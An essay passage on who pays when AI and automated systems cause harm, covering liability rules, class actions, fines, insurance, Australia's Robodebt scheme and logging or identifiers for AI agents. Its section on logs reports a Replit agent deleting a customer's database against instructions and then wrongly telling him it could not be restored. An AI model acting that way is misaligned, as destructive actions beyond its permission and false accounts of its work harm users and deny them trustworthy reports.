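A Canadian tribunal reasoned much like this in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline refused to honour what the chatbot had told him. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.

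The law has several ways to make a company pay.

| Rule | Who pays | What the victim has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | the employer | an employee did wrong in the course of the job |
| Negligence | whoever was careless | a lack of reasonable care caused the harm |
| Product liability | usually the manufacturer | a defect in the product caused the harm |
| Strict liability | whoever carries on the activity | the activity caused the harm |

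Employer's liability is hard to apply to AI because it requires an employee who did wrong. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes the law professor Deborah DeMott, who says an AI system can't be a legal "agent". This gives a company little protection, since courts can treat the system as its tool. Better Markets expects courts to end up close to strict liability for AI agents, especially after a major failure, but it is a campaign group and has only two or three early cases to base this on.

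The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more at scale. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly freezes 10,000 accounts a year, costing each customer £500, and the bank's staff would have wrongly frozen 20,000. Under negligence, the bank could argue that it took reasonable care by choosing the more accurate method, and the customers might get nothing. Under strict liability, the bank would owe £5 million a year and have reason to prevent every error that costs less than £500 to avoid. But if strict liability applied only to AI, the bank might go back to using staff and wrongly freeze twice as many accounts.

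When several companies are involved, *joint liability* lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of them without working out each company's share. That company then has to pursue the others. This handles the financial side of the problem of many hands quite well, and it gives each company a reason to check what its suppliers and customers are doing.

Recent laws have closed some gaps and left others. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Medsker and Virmani note, but its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. Manufacturers will be liable for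 defects without proof of carelessness, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the directive won't compensate someone who loses money because an AI system wrongly refused a payment.

Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose how its AI works. Families have sued the insurer UnitedHealth, which they say used an AI model to refuse care to elderly patients. According to Better Markets, the court let the case proceed and ordered the company to disclose the algorithm to the plaintiffs.

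*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, rather than just as a company's tools. Its reason is that these systems shape information and coordinate behaviour in ways no single person controls. It does not propose legal personhood. The idea may help in designing checks on powerful systems, but it doesn't give a victim anyone new to sue, since a model has no money of its own and punishing it would deter nobody.

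### Ten million losses of five dollars

All these rules depend on someone making a claim. Suppose a retailer's pricing agent overcharges ten million customers by $5 each. The total harm is $50 million, but no customer would sue in an American federal court over $5 when filing costs $405. A chatbot could write a complaint for almost nothing, but the customer would first have to notice the overcharge. If one customer in 100 complains and gets a refund, the retailer pays back $500,000 and keeps $49.5 million.

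Suppose a $2 million test would have caught the fault. The test would have cost less than the harm to society, but four times as much as the company's refunds. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues more generally that organisations building AI systems have little incentive to install proper safeguards because they don't bear the cost of harms spread thinly across society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* similarly criticises privacy bills for relying on individuals to assert their rights against processes that operate at scale.

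A *class action* joins all the claims in one lawsuit, so a case that costs $10 million to bring costs a dollar per customer. Shared software can make such cases easier to argue because everyone in the group can point to the same cause. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over automated screening of job applicants, a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval in May 2025 to a collective claim for age discrimination. Workday had told the court that its software was used in rejecting 1.1 billion applications over the relevant period, but the judge did not accept the size of the group as a reason to refuse approval.

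Many American customers can't join a class action, however, because they have agreed to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration. The Supreme Court upheld such terms in 2011, in a case that began with a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a mobile phone. Lawyers also have to establish who belongs to the group. Cigna disputed whether three of the six patients who sued it did.

A regulator can fine the company without waiting for any customer to sue. To remove the profit, the fine has to allow for the chance that the regulator never finds out. If the company gains $G$ and the chance of a fine is $q$, the fine $F$ must satisfy

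$$F \geq \frac{G}{q}$$

If the chance of being fined is one in four, the fine must be at least $200 million to offset a $50 million gain. The customers may receive none of it, since fines often go to the treasury.

Ohm (2018), a law professor, argues in *Regulating at Scale* that the usual way of setting penalties is wrong for very large companies. American law often multiplies the number of victims by a fixed sum, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped or around $40,000 for each child monitored without parental consent. Ohm thinks the power and harm of some online companies grow faster than the number of people affected, so penalties should too. For example, instead of a flat five dollars per victim, the total penalty for $n$ victims could be $5n^{1.2}$ dollars, where the exponent 1.2 is an arbitrary choice.

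| Victims | Flat penalty | Rising penalty | Rising penalty per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $19,900 | $20 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | $5 million | $50 |
| 10 million | $50 million | $1.26 billion | $126 |

Whether a rising rate is justified depends on the harm. Ten million overcharges of five dollars are ten million small losses, so a flat rate matches them. A rising rate makes sense for a combined record of ten million people's movements, which is worse than ten million separate records because it also shows who meets whom. McKenna and Hartzog make roughly the same distinction between "more" and "different".

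A rising rate also faces practical objections. Someone is more likely to notice a fault that affects ten million people than one that affects ten, so the fine doesn't need to be raised as much to make up for the chance of escaping detection. A company could also reduce the total fine by splitting up. Ten firms with a million victims each would together owe about $790 million under the rising rate, instead of $1.26 billion. And flat penalties can already be enormous. At $10,000 for each of ten million victims, the total is $100 billion, which hardly any company could pay, so laws with rates that high have more trouble with enforcement than with how the fine is calculated.

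Insurance guarantees that money is available without anyone having to settle who was to blame. Matthias mentions it, along with taxation, as a way for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurers can also encourage care by charging less to companies that test their systems. But insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million, with a standard deviation of about $10 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for everyone or for no one, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million, but in one year out of 100 it owes $10 billion. In 2025, some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance also does nothing for the five-dollar customers, because an insurer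 pays only when someone makes a claim.

Good incentives aren't always enough to make a company careful. Knight Capital lost nearly 40 times as much from its faulty program as the $12 million that the SEC later fined it, so the risk of such a loss already gave it a far stronger reason to check its software than any likely fine would have.

### Robodebt

Financial penalties deter even less when the deployer is a government, because taxpayers cover the bill. Australia's Robodebt scheme is one example. It was simple automation whose central step was a division, with no machine learning, but it made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times while officials had every opportunity to stop it.

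A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that people on benefits reported with what their employers told the tax office. Each year, staff investigated the roughly 20,000 files with the largest and most suspicious differences, asking employers for details if necessary. In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace.

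The new system asked people to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the tax office's figure, it divided their earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Take someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Suppose, to keep the rules simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She was entitled to every payment. Averaging gives her an income of

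$$\frac{13 \times 1{,}000}{26} = 500$$

dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would then calculate a debt of

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (500 - 100) = 2{,}600$$

dollars and could add a 10% penalty.

People had to disprove such debts with payslips up to five years old, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. The letters didn't include a phone number for the team responsible, because staff wanted to push people online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through its online version. It was then sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year.

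The errors persisted even though people in government knew about them. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The department then obtained a new opinion supporting averaging from one of its own lawyers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited that report for years.

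Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual cases. It should have referred the rulings to the Department of Social Services for a possible appeal, but the rulings were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018, an outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was unlawful, and the departments never had it finalised. When a woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. Correcting debts one at a time allowed the department to keep using the method on everyone else. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser told it that averages alone could not establish a debt.

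The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. A class action settled in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation for some 400,000 people, an average of about A$280 each. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion and reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The scheme also cost more than it saved. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the government planned to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million.

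Deciding who deserved the blame took much longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development in 2015 and later became prime minister. In March 2026, NACC (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an Australian member of parliament, Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

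This was a problem of many hands, because two departments, their lawyers, several ministers and the Ombudsman each had part of the information, and some withheld theirs from the others. It was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, since the software did what officials had designed it to do. Both people found corrupt were senior officials, so the blame did not fall on the nearest human. Investigators could trace responsibility to these officials because the investigators had the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

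The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when a decision is automated, explain in plain language how the process works, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. It also recommended publishing important tribunal rulings, which would have made it much harder to fix individual cases quietly. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider a new legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney judges that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

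### Tracing a copy to someone who can answer

The Robodebt inquiry needed 115 witnesses, ten months and more than 958,000 government documents to establish who had done what, even though nobody doubted which government ran the system. With AI agents, it may be unclear even who runs the system. If an agent floods a tribunal with false claims or deletes a company's files, the victim may see only an account name and an internet address.

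Good logs would help assign responsibility. Medsker and Virmani want systems to record each action as it happens, including the tools used and the data opened, in a form nobody can alter later. They don't think an explanation the agent writes afterwards can replace this record. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a customer's database despite instructions not to touch it. When the customer, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could restore the data, the agent told him he couldn't, but he then restored it himself.

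The logs would be fairly easy to store. At about four characters per token, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes problem would take up roughly half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting privacy is harder, because a full log of a complaints system would contain every claimant's medical and financial history. A deployer could log a reference to each letter instead of its text, and restrict who can look up the letter. It would also have to decide how long to keep the log. If it deletes everything after a month, a claimant who learns of the mistake a year later will lack the records to prove it, as the Australians without payslips did.

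An *agent identifier* would work like a number plate. Whenever an agent contacted a website or a public office, it would send a code with a digital signature, which others can check but can't easily forge. A registry would hold the name of the person or company behind each code. For most harms, investigators don't need to know which of a million copies acted, since the same deployer answers for all of them. To correct the fault, though, they also need to know which version of the model was running and what instructions it had.

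Number plates also show how identifiers could threaten privacy. They help the victim of a hit-and-run find the driver, but police in Kansas also used them to track a critic's grocery shopping. If someone's agent used the same code everywhere, websites could share records and discover that the same person had asked about knee surgery and complained to the ministry. A different code for each website would prevent this, but the registry could still connect them all, so it would attract hackers and government agencies. The law could require a court order before the registry gives out a name. It could also require public identifiers only from companies and agencies, which have less claim to anonymity than a private person writing a complaint.

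Registering whole systems is less intrusive. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which would show who is responsible for a system without recording what any copy did for any user. But people who intend harm are unlikely to register, and anyone can download the weights of some capable models and run copies without an identifier. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but that would shut out whistleblowers and others with good reason to stay anonymous, as well as some fraudsters.
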